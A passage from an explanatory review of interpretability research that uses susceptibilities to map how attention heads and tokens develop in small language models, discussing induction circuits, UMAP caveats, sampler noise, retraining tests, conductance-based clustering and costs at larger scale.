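| Long, thin body | PC 1 explains 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end |
| Induction patterns separate from word ends | They lie towards opposite ends of PC 2 |
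| Body thickens between steps 9,000 and 17,500 | PC 2's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4% |
| Streak of numbers | Appears only in PC 5 |
| Spacing fin | Not visible in PCs 1 to 3, but average susceptibilities change with the length of the run |
| Fin separates and reattaches | No linear check |

Baker and colleagues had already found the induction circuit with PCA alone, treating each layer separately, so the findings about the circuit don't depend on the picture. In all four training runs, PC 2 distinguished the heads in the circuit from the other heads.

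The fin depends more on UMAP. In a plot of the first three components, which explain 98.4 per cent of the variance, the fin's tokens form a dense cluster among the other spacing tokens. UMAP can reveal such a small difference because many of the 260,000 tokens have almost the same score on PC 1, so the smaller components determine which of them are neighbours. The averages in the table confirm that long runs affect the heads differently, but they don't establish that the tokens form a separate structure, or that it broke away from the body and rejoined it.

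Another reason to interpret PC 1 cautiously is that it may partly measure how easily a disturbance of the whole network worsens the prediction. All the heads contribute to PC 1 in the same direction, which Wang and colleagues interpret as an axis from general expression to general suppression. But the second term of the estimator would produce a similar axis, because it raises or lowers a token's values for all the heads together. Recomputing the covariances with only the sampler that moves one head would show how much of PC 1 remains.

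### Comparing maps across checkpoints

UMAP can rotate or reflect a layout without changing which points are neighbours, so a token's coordinates on one map can't be compared directly with its coordinates on the next. Wang and colleagues add arrows from tail to head but describe no procedure for aligning the maps. A reader can therefore check whether two tokens are still neighbours, but can't measure how far either has moved.

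The researchers also rescale each head's susceptibilities to have the same variance before drawing a map, so the map would stay the same if all of a head's values grew tenfold between checkpoints. The averages for each pattern are better for studying such growth because they keep the original scale.

A joint PCA avoids the alignment problem. Baker and colleagues tried this with whole collections of text instead of single tokens, and cited the original protein study by Amadei and colleagues as a source of the method. At each of 29 checkpoints, they measured how every head responded when the data shifted slightly towards one collection, such as legal text. The responses for each collection formed a path through a 16-dimensional space, and they projected all the paths onto shared components.

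This is essential dynamics with susceptibilities in place of outputs. The first three components explained 85.8, 10.8 and 1.6 per cent of the variance. PC 1 again involved all the heads. PC 2 contrasted one of the previous-token heads with the six second-layer heads outside the induction circuit. The two induction heads featured strongly in PC 3.

Baker and colleagues used the result to check how the heads group together and did not look for turning points. Looking for them would raise the usual problems with uneven checkpoint spacing, since 11 of the 29 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps.

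### Noise from the sampler

Each susceptibility of a token comes from four sampling chains with 100 draws each. If the 400 draws were independent, a correlation close to zero would have a standard error of about 0.05. Successive draws resemble each other, so the real error is larger. If a head has a weak connection to a token, its estimated susceptibility could easily have the wrong sign.

Averages over many tokens are more reliable. In theory, the average response to the tokens in a collection of text should be 10 times the response to the whole collection, because the collection supplied a tenth of the data. Baker and colleagues measured the two separately and found a slope of 9.8 and a correlation of 0.96. They also repeated the PCA with ten different samples of tokens and got similar components each time.

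Neither check shows that a single token's position is accurate. Many tokens share the same sampler draws, so their errors are correlated, and a map could have neat clusters that another set of draws would rearrange. Running new chains for the same tokens and comparing each token's neighbours between runs would directly measure how much the map changes.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood, and a recent result suggests it could be serious in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined LLC estimates for a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. With the standard pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent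 this, the estimates reflected only the pull. Susceptibilities use the same kind of sampling, so at that scale they could describe a damaged version of the network instead of the checkpoint.

### Changing the data and retraining

If the features of the map reflect what the network learned, changing the training data should change them. Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining the small model. In one experiment, they scored training tokens on PC 2. Tokens with strongly negative scores tend to belong to induction patterns. They multiplied the weight of these tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models in each condition.

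With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 4, they formed earlier, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two. These results support the link between PC 2 and the induction circuit. They are weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find the right tokens, because removing repeated sequences with a simple text search might have had much the same effect.

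In one of two other experiments on the fin, Wang and Murfet replaced each run of spaces in the training data with a single space, or with a line break if the run ended in one. They then mapped the retrained model using the original text, so the long runs still appeared as points. The fin's tokens had moved towards the tail and spread out. This is the best evidence that the fin depends on training, though they judged the change from UMAP plots.

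In the opposite experiment, they tried to create a fin by replacing about half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of up to 50. A new fin appeared, with its points ordered by the number of preceding brackets. But they drew this map using the altered text, which contained many long runs of brackets absent from the original. These runs might have formed a fin even for a model that had never trained on them. Mapping the original model with the same altered text would test this.

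### Clusters without a picture

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) relied less on UMAP by finding clusters directly in the susceptibility vectors. They used 780,000 tokens and Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Before clustering, they subtracted each token's average across the heads, which removed the axis that dominated the earlier maps.

They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to the outside. They measured this with conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that leave it. If a group's tokens have 1,000 link ends among them and 200 of those belong to links that leave the group, its conductance is 0.2. A random selection of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

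The procedure found 510 clusters, and most of those in a random sample of 30 had a clear theme. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fall in different clusters, and different letters share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. The vectors therefore reflect more than a token's identity. About half of the clusters also matched features found in Pythia-70M by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts.

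Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by writing a token's vector as a sum over patterns in the data. Each term is how far a pattern accounts for the token, multiplied by how strongly the model responds to that pattern. Two tokens can therefore be close because they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or because the model doesn't respond to whatever distinguishes them. This predicts that tokens should move apart during development when the model learns the difference between them.

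Calculating conductance at every checkpoint would test that prediction without UMAP. If a cluster forms as the model learns a pattern, its conductance should fall at that time. But Gordon and colleagues analysed finished models, so their clusters don't yet show when anything developed.

They checked whether the clusters persist in larger models. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the conductance of the original clusters stayed well below 1. But random selections of tokens are an easy baseline to beat, because some clusters contain only occurrences of a single token, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. A stricter test would compare each cluster with random occurrences of the same tokens. Searching for new clusters in the larger models found only 241 to 358, perhaps because sampling is harder in those models or because their responses overlap more.

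### Larger models and other systems

Cost is an obstacle to mapping the development of larger models. Each head needs its own sampling run, and Baker and colleagues report spending around $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at one checkpoint. Measuring all 154 public checkpoints at that rate would cost about $770,000. As with the LLC, essential dynamics could be a cheaper first pass.

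Measuring fewer quantities also reduces the computation needed. Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied susceptibilities to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses for use in training other models. They measured how each training example affected the losses on three parts of a benchmark, rather than measuring every head. They used the results to reweight the examples and reduce the model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the part where style favored the wrong answer, but fell by 14.0 points where style favored the right one. The measurements were therefore informative enough to guide training at that scale, though the study didn't map tokens or follow development.

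Researchers can also track a single susceptibility without a map. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the motion of colliding grains. One susceptibility changed sign at about the time the model learned to resolve collisions. A change of sign is easier to date than a change in the shape of a cloud of points.

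No one has a complete description of a language model's internal structure to check these measurements against. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) avoids this problem by studying susceptibilities in noisy versions of Turing machines, simple theoretical computers whose internal structure is known exactly.
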